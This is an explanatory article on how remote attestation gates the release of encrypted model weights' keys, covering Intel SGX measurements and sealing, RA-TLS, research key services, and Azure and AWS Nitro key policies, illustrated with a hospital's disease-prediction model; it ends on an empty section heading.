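# Remote Attestation as the Gate to Model Decryption Keys

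## Why encrypted models need a key service that checks the requester

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed proof of which program it is running. In attestation-gated key release, a service that holds decryption keys uses that proof to release a key only to a program that the secret's owner approved in advance. Engineers developed the idea for secrets in general, and it matters for artificial intelligence because a trained model is a large file of numbers (its weights), and anyone who copies that file in readable form has the model.

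*SeSeMI* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a design for running models on rented servers, gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on its patients' electronic health records to predict disease and uploads it to a commercial cloud. Patients and doctors send records to the cloud and get predictions back. Since the cloud company runs the machines, it can read the model and every record that arrives. It could also pass the model to someone else, or answer requests from people the hospital never approved, without the hospital finding out. Hu and colleagues add that an attacker holding the model might extract patients' data from it, including data about people who never sent the cloud anything.

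Even if the cloud company is honest, a single malicious employee or exploited software flaw can give an attacker control of the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones).

### Where encryption stops

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, distinguishes data at rest in storage, data in transit over a network and data in use by a program in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Standard encryption protects data well in storage and transit, so the hospital can upload an encrypted model and patients can send encrypted records. But inference, running a trained model on new input, multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the patient's record, and ordinary software needs both in plaintext to do that. Some program on the cloud's machine therefore has to hold the keys during inference.

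Homomorphic encryption is the one real exception, because it lets a computer calculate on data that stay encrypted throughout. The consortium rates its speed and the size of data it can handle as low compared with ordinary computing, and notes that by itself it doesn't assure that the computer performed the right operations. The hospital therefore still has to decide which program gets the keys.

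Encryption does at least shrink the thing to protect. Cloud services usually apply it in two layers, a practice they call envelope encryption. Following the steps in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, the hospital would generate a data key $K_D$ on its own machines and encrypt the weights $W$ with it. A key service, the system that stores keys and decides whether to release them, would then encrypt the data key under a wrapping key $K_W$:

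$$C = \mathrm{Enc}(K_D, W), \qquad E = \mathrm{Enc}(K_W, K_D)$$

The hospital stores $C$ and $E$ side by side. To read the weights, a program sends $E$ to the key service, gets $K_D$ back, and decrypts $C$ itself. The wrapping key never leaves the service, and the weights never enter it. Google's service accepts at most 64 KiB at a time for direct encryption, far less than a large model. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, notes that putting the same data under a different wrapping key requires re-encrypting only the small data key. When the data are a model's weights, the data key is the model key. Some designs, such as SeSeMI, store the model key directly in the key service, but the problem of who may have it is the same.

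Envelope encryption cannot solve that problem by adding layers. The wrapping key can itself be wrapped under another key, but AWS notes that the chain must end in a root key that stays in plaintext somewhere. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, compares a key to the combination of a safe. An adversary who can get the service to unwrap $E$ is in the same position as one who knows the combination. The model's protection therefore depends on the release rule, which is the set of conditions that the key service checks before it releases a key.

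### Why a password is a weak condition

A key service ordinarily releases a key to a program that presents a credential. The program logs in with a password or under an account role that has permission to use the key. According to NIST, once an entity is authenticated, it has every privilege attached to its role.

A credential shows only that the requester holds it. Intel's *Attestation patterns*, part of the documentation for its attestation service, warns that an attacker with a stolen credential may trick the key service into releasing keys. In the hospital's case, the credential sits in the memory of the cloud machine that runs the prediction program, where whoever controls the operating system can read it. An insider could also alter the program so that it logs in as usual and then saves a copy of the decrypted weights. Either way, the key service would receive the same valid login as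 from the original program, so it needs information about the program itself to tell the difference.

### Enclaves, measurements and evidence

The first requirement is an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment on the cloud's machine whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which calls this a trusted execution environment, asks for assurance that outsiders cannot view the data inside or alter the data or code. Outsiders include the operating system, the hypervisor, the administrators and the owner of the building. The consortium insists on hardware because an attacker who breaks into a lower layer of a computer can usually get around protections in the layers above it. Intel's SGX, which SeSeMI uses, isolates a single process. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV isolate a whole virtual machine, so the model's owner has to trust much more software.

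A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into the enclave. The hash is a short, fixed-length value, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same result. If someone changes one instruction in the prediction program, the measurement changes too. Anyone with the same code can compute the expected value independently, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on the cloud provider for it. The measurement usually serves as the enclave identity, which a key service uses to recognise an enclave, though some services use the key that signed the code instead.

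If measurements were unsigned, a dishonest operator could send the expected measurement while running a different program. The processor therefore uses a key held in the hardware to sign attestation evidence, a statement that reports the enclave's measurement and the state of the platform.

A message can be authenticated with a message authentication code (MAC) or a digital signature. With a MAC, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares. Since the same key makes and checks the tag, anyone able to check a tag could also have made it. With a digital signature, the owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which does not help them sign. A recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, a property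 that *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) calls non-repudiation.

The difference matters for a chip whose evidence has to convince hospitals, patients and key services with no previous connection to it. With MACs, each of them would need the chip's secret key and could then forge its evidence. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues allow shared secret keys in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general account of attestation, but the party that checks the evidence must then keep a list of those keys secure.

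That party is the verifier, which checks attestation evidence against trusted hardware keys and expected values. It needs no prior record of the particular chip, because the manufacturer issues a certificate for the chip's public key and the verifier stores the manufacturer's own key in advance. The verifier therefore has to trust the manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues warn that if someone compromises the attestation keys in the chip or in the factory, attackers can forge evidence.

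The hospital gives the key service an access list that specifies which enclave identity may receive which key, and for which user. An entry might pair the disease model with one measurement and one patient.

The cloud company may control the network between the enclave and the key service, so two more protections are needed. The key has to travel over a secure channel, an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave rather than elsewhere on the machine. The evidence also has to be new, because an operator could record evidence from an approved enclave and present it again later. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, a fresh random value, as a challenge, and the processor includes it in what it signs. A matching nonce shows that the processor signed after the challenge. Birkholz and colleagues call the resulting date rough, because the processor may have taken the measurement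 long before it signed, for instance when the machine started, and the machine's state may change just afterward.

### The release, step by step

The exchange between the hospital's prediction program and the key service goes as follows. The details vary by product, but the order is broadly the same.

1. The enclave on the cloud's server requests the key to the disease model, on behalf of a named patient. The key service replies with a nonce.
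2. The enclave creates a new key pair and passes the public key and the nonce to the processor. The processor signs a statement that contains both of them along with the measurement and the platform's state, and the enclave sends this evidence back.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys, confirms that the nonce is the one just issued, and checks that the platform's state is acceptable.
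4. The key service compares the measurement with the access list. If no entry joins this measurement to this model and this patient, it refuses.
5. The key service encrypts the model key with the public key from the evidence and sends it. The matching private key exists only in the enclave's memory, so an operator who copies the message off the network cannot open it.

The enclave can now decrypt the weights and run the model. In SeSeMI the same exchange also delivers the patient's request key, which decrypts the patient's record and encrypts the answer.

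The verifier in step 3 may be part of the key service or a separate company's product. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. In the passport model, the enclave sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that result to the key service. In the background-check model, the enclave sends its evidence to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In both models, a separate verifier means the key service does not have to handle every chip maker's format and keys, but the hospital has to trust one more party.

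An older key service may not be able to read the verifier's result. For that case, Intel describes a broker, a program that runs under an account with permission to fetch keys, checks the result, and passes the key along. This is a practical fix, but the key service is still releasing keys to an account, so the attestation check protects the keys only as well as the broker and its login are protected.

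Birkholz and colleagues include the release of a model key among their standard uses of attestation, but in their example the untrusted party is the customer. A manufacturer sells devices containing an encrypted model and wants to keep the model's details from the customers who own the devices. The protocol works the same way whoever the untrusted party is. It requires only that the model's owner and the machine's operator be different people, or at least that the owner would rather not rely on the operator.

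### What a match establishes

A match between the measurement and an entry in the list is good evidence that one exact program is running, unmodified, in an enclave on a genuine processor of an accepted kind. A valid login establishes much less, because a copied password can be used from any program. If someone copies the approved prediction program and starts it elsewhere, the copy will handle the model the same way as the original.

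Checking that a machine is of an accepted kind is not always enough. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that uses attestation to control access to its network and wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Evidence from a genuine chip does not by itself show that the chip is in the hospital's chosen data centre. Location matters because someone with physical possession of a machine can attempt attacks that a remote intruder cannot, and the consortium says enclaves are not meant to stop long-term, invasive attacks on the hardware. A verifier can instead trust only a list of individual devices, but the list takes more work to maintain.

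A match also does not show that the program is safe, since a carelessly written program has a valid hash too. Hu and colleagues assume that the code in the enclave has no vulnerabilities, and suggest that static analysis (examining code without running it) can establish this because the code only loads a model and runs inference. This seems reasonable for the 780 lines they add in the enclave program that runs the model. But those lines are built on existing inference frameworks that also run inside the enclave, and the assumption has to hold for them too.

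Code can leak secrets even when all its results are correct. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that does extra work for each 1 in a secret number, so its running time and power use reveal something about the number. The programmer has to prevent this by adding a dummy operation for each 0, and none of the five steps would detect that the operation was missing.

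So someone has to judge the code before its measurement goes on the list, either by reading it or by relying on someone who has. If researchers later find a flaw in the approved program, its measurement stays the same, so the key service will keep releasing the model key to it until someone authorized to change the list removes the entry.

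## 2013 to 2019: a program's measured identity becomes the condition for a secret

Engineers could tie a secret to a measurement before Intel designed enclaves. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip found in many PCs that stores keys and can measure the software a computer starts. In a measured boot, each stage of the startup code hashes the next stage before running it, and the TPM combines the hashes into a single value. The TPM can sign that value for a remote party. It can also encrypt a secret that it will decrypt only when the value is the same again, meaning the machine has started the same software.

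The running value covers too much for the hospital's disease model. It reflects everything the machine started, from firmware to operating system, so the hospital would have to judge all of it, and again whenever the cloud company installed a patch. Even then, an administrator of the approved operating system could read the prediction program's memory. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) described Intel's alternative, SGX. The processor measures a single enclave and protects its memory, so the owner of a secret has to trust only the enclave's code and the processor's hardware and firmware. Developers ship the program without secrets. After installation, it proves its identity to a service provider and receives its secrets over the network.

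### How the processor measures an enclave

Ordinary, untrusted software builds the enclave by copying memory pages into it. This is safe because the processor keeps a log of the construction, recording the contents of the pages (code, data, stack and heap), their position in the enclave and their security flags. When the builder issues the final instruction, the processor fixes the SHA-256 hash of the log as the enclave's measurement, which Intel calls MRENCLAVE:

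$$\text{MRENCLAVE} = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{log of page contents, positions and flags})$$

A builder can leave out a page, move one, or make a read-only page writable, but each change produces a different measurement, so the builder cannot hide it.

The hash does not cover anything the enclave loads after it starts. In SeSeMI, Hu and colleagues leave the models and the patients' records outside the measurement, so one approved program can serve many models. They compile some settings into the program, such as the number of requests it handles at once and whether it keeps keys between requests. Changing any of these settings gives the program a new identity.

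MRENCLAVE is also the same whether an enclave runs in production mode or in debug mode, which lets outside software inspect the enclave's memory. The processor therefore reports the mode separately, and a verifier has to check it along with the hash.

### From report to quote

To prove its identity, an enclave first requests a report from the processor. The report contains the enclave's identity, its mode, the security level of the hardware, and 256 bits that the enclave chooses. Those bits can hold the hash of a longer message, such as a public key together with the answer to a verifier's challenge, and so tie the whole message to the enclave.

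The processor protects the report with a message authentication code, using a key that only the processor and one chosen enclave on the same machine can obtain. That enclave can use the code to check that the report came from the processor it runs on, but a hospital across the network cannot.

Intel solves this problem with a special enclave called the Quoting Enclave. It receives the report, checks the authentication code, and replaces it with a digital signature made with a private key that only the Quoting Enclave can use. The signed result, which Intel calls a quote, is SGX's form of attestation evidence. Anati and colleagues tie the signing key to the version of the processor's firmware, so the key represents both the chip and its firmware version. The platform should get a new key after a firmware update.

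The signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, is a group signature. A verifier uses one public key for a whole group of chips and learns that a genuine member signed, but not which one. An optional mode lets the verifier recognise a platform it has checked before. Intel wanted to keep services from tracking people through their computers, which is a reasonable aim for laptops, but the anonymity is a drawback for a hospital that wants to know whose data centre the chip is in.

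Intel left some important aspects of SGX undocumented, so outsiders had to take part of the design on trust. Costan and Devadas (2016) gathered the public information on SGX in *Intel SGX Explained* but had to guess at those aspects.

### Storage keys that follow from identity

An enclave loses its memory when it exits. To keep a secret for the next run, it has to encrypt the secret and leave it on a disk that the machine's operator controls, and then it needs a key that it can get back and the operator cannot. Intel's solution, which it calls sealing, is to have the processor compute such a key on request:

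$$K_{\text{seal}} = f(\text{chip secret},\ \text{owner value},\ \text{enclave identity},\ \text{version numbers})$$

The processor fills in the identity itself, so a program cannot request another program's key. The key does not need to be stored, because the same enclave on the same chip gets the same key each time. A different chip produces a different key, so sealed secrets on a copied disk cannot be read elsewhere. The owner value is a number that the machine's owner can change before selling or lending the machine, which makes every sealed secret unreadable until the old number is restored.

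Sealing doesn't stop an operator from replacing a sealed file with an older version. Anati and colleagues note that an enclave can detect this rollback using counters that only go up, if the platform provides them.

### Exact hash or signer

The enclave identity in that formula can be either MRENCLAVE or MRSIGNER. MRSIGNER is the hash of the public key of whoever signed the program, usually its developer. The developer signs a certificate that contains the expected MRENCLAVE. When the enclave starts, the processor checks the signature, compares the expected MRENCLAVE with the one it has just computed, and records MRSIGNER only if both checks succeed.

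Two security version numbers accompany these identities. The developer assigns one and raises it when a release fixes a security flaw, so several releases with different features can share a number. The other belongs to the hardware and reflects its firmware updates. An enclave can request the sealing keys for its own security version or earlier ones, but not later ones.

Suppose that the hospital's prediction program writes part of each patient's record to an error log outside the enclave. A developer deletes the line responsible. The repaired program's MRENCLAVE bears no resemblance to the old one, so a key service that compares hashes cannot tell a one-line repair from a completely different program. The hospital signs the new program with its usual key and raises the security version from 1 to 2. Who gets the model key then depends on the release rule:

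| Release rule | Old program (leaks) | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| MRENCLAVE of the old program | receives the key | refused |
| Hospital's MRSIGNER, security version 1 or higher | receives the key | receives the key |
| Hospital's MRSIGNER, security version 2 or higher | refused | receives the key |

Under the first rule, the repaired program is denied access while the leaking one keeps it. The second rule admits the repaired program without extra work for the hospital, but it still admits the leaking one. Under the third, the hospital can admit the repaired program and block the leaking one with a single edit that raises the minimum version.

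All three rules stop an insider at the cloud company who adds a line that copies the weights. The altered program has a different hash and, because the insider does not have the hospital's signing key, a different signer.

But a signer rule approves in advance everything that the hospital's key will sign. That might include a test build that logs its inputs, or an unrelated product, unless the key service also checks the product number that the signer assigns. Anyone who stole the signing key could write a program that qualifies for the model key. An exact hash prevents all of this, but it requires a new approval for every release. Cloud companies later faced the same choice when they wrote enclave identities into their key policies. For something as valuable as a model's weights, the exact hash seems worth the trouble if releases are rare.

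Sealed files work similarly. If the old program sealed the model key to its MRENCLAVE, the repaired one cannot open the file and must go back to the key service. If the old program sealed it to MRSIGNER, the repaired program can request the key for security version 1, open the file, and seal it again under version 2, whose key the old program cannot get. However, the old program can still open any copy of a file it sealed earlier. Anati and colleagues recommend sealing to the exact hash when old data should not outlive a flawed program, as with a login credential that the provider can cancel and replace. The hospital's equivalent of replacing the credential would be to encrypt the weights again under a new model key.

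### Evidence inside a TLS certificate

With a quote, the hospital knows which program it is dealing with and has a public key that belongs to that program, but it still needs an encrypted connection. Intel's developer kit supplied a key exchange that produced a shared secret, and developers had to build a connection from it themselves. TLS, the protocol that secures websites, already provided a well-tested connection. Norton and Titus (2016) proposed combining TLS with SGX attestation in a student report, *Trusted Execution Development*, and built a basic server that did so. Later systems adopted the version from Intel's research division, now known as RA-TLS, which Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018) described in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*.

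A website normally proves itself with a certificate in which a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. In RA-TLS the processor takes the authority's place:

1. The enclave generates a new key pair when it starts and does not save the private key.
2. It puts a hash of the public key in the free field of its report, and the Quoting Enclave turns the report into a quote.
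3. It sends the quote to Intel's attestation service, which replies with a signed verification report.
4. It writes that report, Intel's signature and Intel's certificates into a TLS certificate, and signs the certificate itself.

The party at the other end then confirms that the certificate behind Intel's signature chains to Intel's trusted certificate and that the signature is valid for the verification report. It hashes the public key in the TLS certificate and compares the result with the free field. It also compares MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER with the expected values. If any check fails, it ends the connection.

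Checking the public key against the hash is meant to show that the encrypted channel ends inside the measured enclave. It prevents a relay, in which a compromised machine presents another machine's evidence as its own, because the compromised machine lacks the private key that matches the hash. *Separate but Together*, a later paper by Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, states the same requirement for attested TLS, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers questioned whether such protocols meet it.

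RA-TLS also gives a weaker guarantee of freshness than a challenge with a nonce. Sardar's (2024) comparison of attested TLS designs lists RA-TLS as having no attestation nonce in its key exchange. Knauth and colleagues rely on the timestamp in the reply from Intel's service, and expect the enclave to fetch a new quote perhaps once a day. The party that checks the certificate decides how old a report it will accept. If Intel stopped vouching for a platform at noon, a checker that accepts day-old reports could still admit it that evening. In return, the checker never has to contact Intel, and the enclave can reuse one certificate for many connections.

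Most of the appeal was practical, because Knauth and colleagues did not change the TLS protocol or its software. The TLS libraries they examined let an application add its own certificate check, and they integrated the design with OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS. A certificate grew from about 1,100 bytes to about 6,200. The main drawback was that ordinary clients such as browsers reject a certificate signed by its owner instead of a recognized authority. This doesn't matter between an enclave and a key service, because the developers of the two programs can add the new checks to both.

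Both ends can present such a certificate, so the enclave can check the key service in the same handshake. SeSeMI, by Hu and colleagues, works this way and compiles the key service's identity into the prediction program. Pointing the program at an impostor would require changing it, and the changed program would no longer match the access list.

### BarbiE: the owner supplies a list

Two of the people behind RA-TLS had already worked on a key service that attests programs that request secrets. *Intel® SGX Enabled Key Manager Service with OpenStack Barbican* (Chakrabarti, Baker and Vij, 2017) describes BarbiE, an enclave for Barbican, the key manager of the open-source cloud software OpenStack. The company Fortanix was already offering a key service built on SGX, but Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell from its documentation whether it attested its clients.

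Barbican stores users' secrets in a database, encrypted under a master key. Operators could protect the master key with dedicated hardware, which is expensive and hard to scale, or with a software alternative, which is vulnerable to software attacks. BarbiE keeps the master key in an enclave, performs all encryption there, and seals the key when writing it to disk. A sealing key never leaves its chip, so a master key sealed on one server cannot be unsealed on another. If there are several servers, an administrator has to attest the enclave on each one and send it the same master key.

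Clients can attest BarbiE before giving it a secret, and BarbiE can attest clients before returning one. The owner of a secret may supply an access list of other programs allowed to receive it, identified by signer, measurement, and the security versions of the program and the processor.

The prototype was narrower. It recorded only MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER, and let an owner choose one of three policies for a project:

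- The requester's measurement must equal that of the owner's enclave.
- The requester's signer must equal that of the owner's enclave.
- The requester's measurement must appear in a list that the owner has stored.

In OpenStack, an owner would want the list because one component, Cinder, creates the key for an encrypted disk and another, Nova, uses it when attaching the disk to a virtual machine. The two have different hashes, so the strictest policy would keep Nova out. An owner that does not run in an enclave can use only the list, presumably because there is no owner's enclave to compare with the requester's. Under any of the policies, Chakrabarti and colleagues advise that the requester's security version should be at least as high as that of the program that stored the secret, so that a flawed old version cannot retrieve secrets stored by its repaired successor.

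BarbiE also had to protect its database, since an attacker who could move one customer's encrypted key into another customer's record might then request that key legitimately. The enclave ties each encrypted session key to its project's identifier, and decryption fails if the two do not match. The prototype lacked rollback protection, so an attacker could restore an old record undetected.

The enclave slowed requests only slightly, from an average of 343 milliseconds with ordinary Barbican to 378 on one server. Two limits matter more to a model's owner. Existing Barbican clients could keep using their old login tokens, so for them the release still depended on a credential rather than a measured program. The policies also applied to whole projects. Each entry in the prototype paired a project with a program and could not specify a particular patient, though Chakrabarti and colleagues say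 that rules for single secrets would be an easy extension.

### S-FaaS: one set of keys for every worker

*S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) addresses a setting where the client cannot attest the program in advance. In function-as-a-service, a customer uploads a small program, and the cloud company starts short-lived copies of it on any free server as requests come in. A client has to encrypt its input before anyone knows which enclave will process it. Alder and colleagues presented the work at a cloud security workshop in London in November 2019.

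Alder and colleagues put a key distribution enclave between the clients and the workers. It generates three key pairs, one for agreeing on encryption keys with clients, one for signing results, and one for signing the bill. Its quote covers its own identity, the hashes of the three public keys, and the MRENCLAVE of the only worker program that may have the private keys. A client that has checked this one quote knows which program can read its input. The distribution enclave then attests each worker before handing over the keys, which Alder and colleagues call transitive attestation. The distribution enclave needs only 195 lines of its own code.

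The measurement does not identify the function a worker runs, however. Each worker contains a JavaScript interpreter, into which the cloud company loads whatever function a customer has uploaded, so all workers share one MRENCLAVE. The client therefore has to send a hash of the function it wants along with its encrypted input, and the worker stops if it has loaded a different one. Without that check, an approved worker could run a function that published the client's data. The same problem arises whenever an enclave loads code after the processor has measured it.

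Hu and colleagues criticise S-FaaS for giving every copy of a function the same key, which rules out fine-grained control over which users may use a model. Alder and colleagues describe even broader sharing, in which one key set may serve any number of workers, whatever function each of them runs. Each client agrees on its own encryption key with the workers, so clients cannot read one another's messages. But the distribution enclave releases the keys to any worker whose program has the right hash, without checking whom the worker is acting for. A function meant only for certain people has to check authorisation itself, for instance by looking for a password in the decrypted input.

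Because the keys are shared so widely, one compromised worker also endangers the data of every function that uses the same set. To limit the damage, Alder and colleagues let the cloud company build a function's or client's name into the worker program, which gives that worker its own MRENCLAVE and so its own keys. They suggest doing this for large customers and leaving the rest on general-purpose workers. With exact hashes as the only identity, a hospital that wanted to distinguish its patients this way would need a separate worker program for each one.

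## From 2020: cloud key services write enclave identity into the key's policy

BarbiE and S-FaaS were research prototypes, so a hospital that wanted either one would have had to run its own key service. The large clouds already ran key services for their customers. In 2020 AWS launched Nitro Enclaves and extended its existing Key Management Service (KMS) to check their attestation evidence. A customer could reserve a key for one measured program by adding a condition to the key's policy, the document that specifies which accounts may do what with the key. Microsoft built a similar feature into Azure, and Intel built a separate product that adds the check to other companies' key stores.

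### Who checks the evidence

Many key stores cannot process attestation evidence. HashiCorp Vault, for example, does not work directly with any attestation service, according to Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024). Intel's product, a broker of the kind described earlier, stands between the enclave and the key store. It keeps a policy for each key and fetches the key only if the evidence satisfies that policy. It supports both arrangements that Birkholz and colleagues distinguish.

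In passport mode, the enclave has its evidence checked, then takes the result to the broker. Intel (2024) demonstrates this with an encrypted machine-learning model. A program in a TDX virtual machine creates a key pair and sends the public key with its evidence to Trust Authority, Intel's verification service. Trust Authority returns a signed token that contains the public key, and the program presents the token to the broker. If the values in the token match the policy, the broker requests the model key from the key store, which applies its own policy. The broker then encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

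In background-check mode, the enclave arrives without a token and the broker arranges the check:

1. The program requests the model key.
2. The broker looks up which kind of enclave the key's policy requires, gets a nonce from Trust Authority, and passes it to the program.
3. The program obtains a quote and sends it to the broker with the nonce and its public key.
4. The broker forwards all of this to Trust Authority, which checks it and returns a signed token.
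5. The broker compares the token with the policy and, if everything matches, sends the encrypted key.

The broker gets the same kind of token with a background check or a passport. A background check adds an exchange to every release, but the evidence is tied to a challenge from that request. With a passport, the broker doesn't have to contact the verifier, and the enclave can reuse the passport until it expires.

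By default, Intel Trust Authority issues a token whether or not the evidence satisfies the customer's policies, and lists in the token which policies matched (Intel, 2025). A key service that checked only the token's signature could therefore release a key to an enclave that had failed those policies. In April 2024 Intel added an option to withhold the token unless every policy matches.

Azure's Secure Key Release uses the passport arrangement. As Microsoft describes it, the customer creates an exportable key in Azure Key Vault and attaches a release policy. The vault must keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and computes with them. The prediction program would run in a confidential virtual machine, send the AMD processor's evidence to Microsoft's attestation service, and receive a token valid for eight hours. It would then give the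 vault the token and an ordinary login for an account with permission to release keys. The vault checks the token against the policy and encrypts the key with a public key from the token.

Someone who copied the token during its eight-hour lifetime could not read the reply without the private key. But a machine that Microsoft's service approved at nine in the morning could still use its token at four in the afternoon, even if it would have failed a new check at ten.

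The policy in Microsoft's walkthrough requires a genuine AMD processor with the right protections and a virtual machine that complies with Azure's standards. It doesn't identify the program, so if the hospital copied it unchanged, any compliant machine with the right login could get the model key, whatever software it ran. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes stricter conditions, such as requiring an SGX program's exact hash, its signer, a particular virtual machine, or a hash of the rules for which containers may run.

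These policies are easy to get wrong. Microsoft describes one example as checking the signer or the exact hash, but the policy joins the two conditions with "allOf", which requires both. Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about whether a policy can set a minimum security version. According to the walkthrough, policies can test only for equality, but one of the examples uses "greater".

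Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* confirms that Azure's vault accepts tokens only from Microsoft's own attestation service. The company that runs the machine therefore also checks the evidence and holds the key. Jegan, Cecchetti and Swift object in *Bellerophon* that customers of such a service must completely trust the cloud provider's complex software, which removes much of the reason for using an enclave.

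Customers have practical reasons to let the cloud key service check enclaves for them. A customer who does the checking instead needs a verifier that is online whenever an enclave starts, and a commercial-grade program for managing secrets can have 650,000 lines of code. Jegan and colleagues found that, with a network delay of 10 milliseconds, attestation lengthened startup by 40 to 400 percent compared with published figures for AWS's short-lived functions.

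An independent verifier such as Trust Authority divides the job, though Jegan and colleagues say it adds a lot to what the customer must trust. In April 2025 Intel added support for Google's Confidential Space, then in private preview, so that a company other than Google could verify Google's machines. A single provider may be enough for a hospital that mainly fears an intruder or one dishonest employee. AI developers faced the same choice when deciding where to put the key service for their own model weights.

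### Nitro Enclaves and AWS KMS

AWS combines the roles even more closely, because KMS checks the evidence itself, without a separate verifier or token. A Nitro enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a customer splits off from a rented one, called the parent instance. AWS's hypervisor measures the enclave and signs the evidence, which AWS calls an attestation document.

The enclave protects the model from the hospital's own administrators and from anyone who breaks into the parent instance. Protection from AWS itself depends on trusting AWS, which makes the platform, signs the evidence, checks it and stores the key. Jegan and colleagues leave Nitro out of their analysis, which assumes that the hardware maker and the cloud company do not collude against the customer. AWS (2026) says that the Nitro design has eliminated operator access since 2017 and that the security firm NCC reviewed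 its claims in 2023. A customer can consider that review, but can get evidence about the machine actually in use only from AWS.

The document reports an enclave's measurements in numbered platform configuration registers (PCRs), a name borrowed from the TPM. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* defines six of them:

| Register | What the hash covers | What a policy can require with it |
|---|---|---|
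| PCR0 | The enclave image file | One exact build |
| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and startup files | One kernel |
| PCR2 | The application | One application |
| PCR3 | The account role of the parent instance | A machine with that role |
| PCR4 | The parent instance's ID | One particular virtual machine |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image | Any image from that signer |

The build tool prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 when a developer creates the image, and adds PCR8 if the developer signs it. The customer computes PCR3 separately:

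$$\text{PCR3} = \mathrm{SHA384}(\text{48 zero bytes} \,\|\, \text{identifier of the role})$$

Anyone who knows the role's identifier can calculate PCR3. It is still useful as a condition because the hypervisor fills in the register, so a program cannot choose the value. PCR4 is known only after the parent instance has started, and a policy that checks it has to change whenever the instance does.

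When an enclave runs in debug mode, every register in its attestation document is zero. A key policy that requires a real hash therefore rejects debug enclaves without the separate check that SGX needs.

The hospital first applies envelope encryption, with the wrapping key in KMS, and uploads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key to storage. The release then goes as follows:

1. The enclave creates a key pair and asks the hypervisor for an attestation document that contains the registers and the public key.
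2. It sends KMS a Decrypt request with the encrypted data key, the attestation document and the credentials of an account role.
3. KMS verifies AWS's signature on the document and its date, and compares the registers and the role with the key's policy.
4. KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the public key from the document.
5. The enclave opens the reply with its private key and decrypts the weights.

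An ordinary Decrypt reply contains the data key in plaintext. In the reply to an attested request, AWS leaves that field empty and supplies only

$$R = \mathrm{Enc}(PK_{\text{enclave}}, K_D)$$

where $PK_{\text{enclave}}$ is the enclave's public key. The parent instance passes messages between the enclave and KMS, but it cannot read $R$.

The hospital needs both the policy condition and the encrypted reply. Without the condition, a program outside the enclave could send an ordinary request with the same role and get the plaintext key. If KMS checked the condition but replied in plaintext, whoever controlled the parent instance could read the key on its way to the enclave.

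### A sample policy

The following policy, in AWS's format, covers the wrapping key for the disease model. The account number is a placeholder, and the hash is shortened from 96 characters.

```json
{
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "DiseaseModelEnclave",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/prediction"},
      "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
      "Resource": "*",
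      "Condition": {
        "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
          "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "4be17a...c09d"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "HospitalKeyAdministrators",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/key-admin"},
      "Action": ["kms:DescribeKey", "kms:GetKeyPolicy", "kms:PutKeyPolicy"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

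KMS refuses any request that no statement allows. A statement applies only if the role, the operation and every condition match, which gives these results:

| Request | Role | PCR0 in the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved image asks to decrypt | prediction | Matches | KMS sends the data key, encrypted to the enclave |
| Changed image asks to decrypt | prediction | Differs | Refused |
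| Program outside the enclave asks to decrypt | prediction | No evidence | Refused |
| Administrator asks to decrypt | key-admin | No evidence | Refused |
| Administrator asks to replace the policy | key-admin | Not required | Allowed |

The program outside the enclave has a valid login, but AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* specifies that a request without a valid attestation document cannot satisfy the condition. The administrator cannot decrypt because no policy statement allows the key-admin role to do so. The last row shows a serious weakness in the gate.

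A similar policy can fail for a less obvious reason. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, includes an example with an almost identical enclave statement. Its other statement allows every KMS operation to an identity whose name ends in "root". Here "root" means the whole account, not just its root user, so the account's administrators can grant all those permissions to any role, with no attestation.

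KMS puts this statement in a key's policy by default. AWS's *Default key policy* explains that the statement prevents lockouts, because the root user is the only identity a customer cannot delete without closing the account. Trail of Bits recommends naming a specific user or role instead, or explicitly denying everyone else. AWS suggests a smaller change, which removes Decrypt from the account's permissions but still lets account administrators edit the policy.

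In September 2025 AWS extended the same check from enclaves to whole rented machines. Customers could already set up a machine that their own administrators could not log in to, but AWS (2025) acknowledges that customers had no way to verify that a given machine had that setup. A customer now builds a machine image with a reference measurement of all its contents. A virtual TPM on the running machine reports the actual measurement, and KMS compares the two before it allows use of the key. The hospital could then run its prediction program without fitting it into an enclave, but it would have to approve the whole operating system as well as the program.

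### Gaps between the evidence and the request

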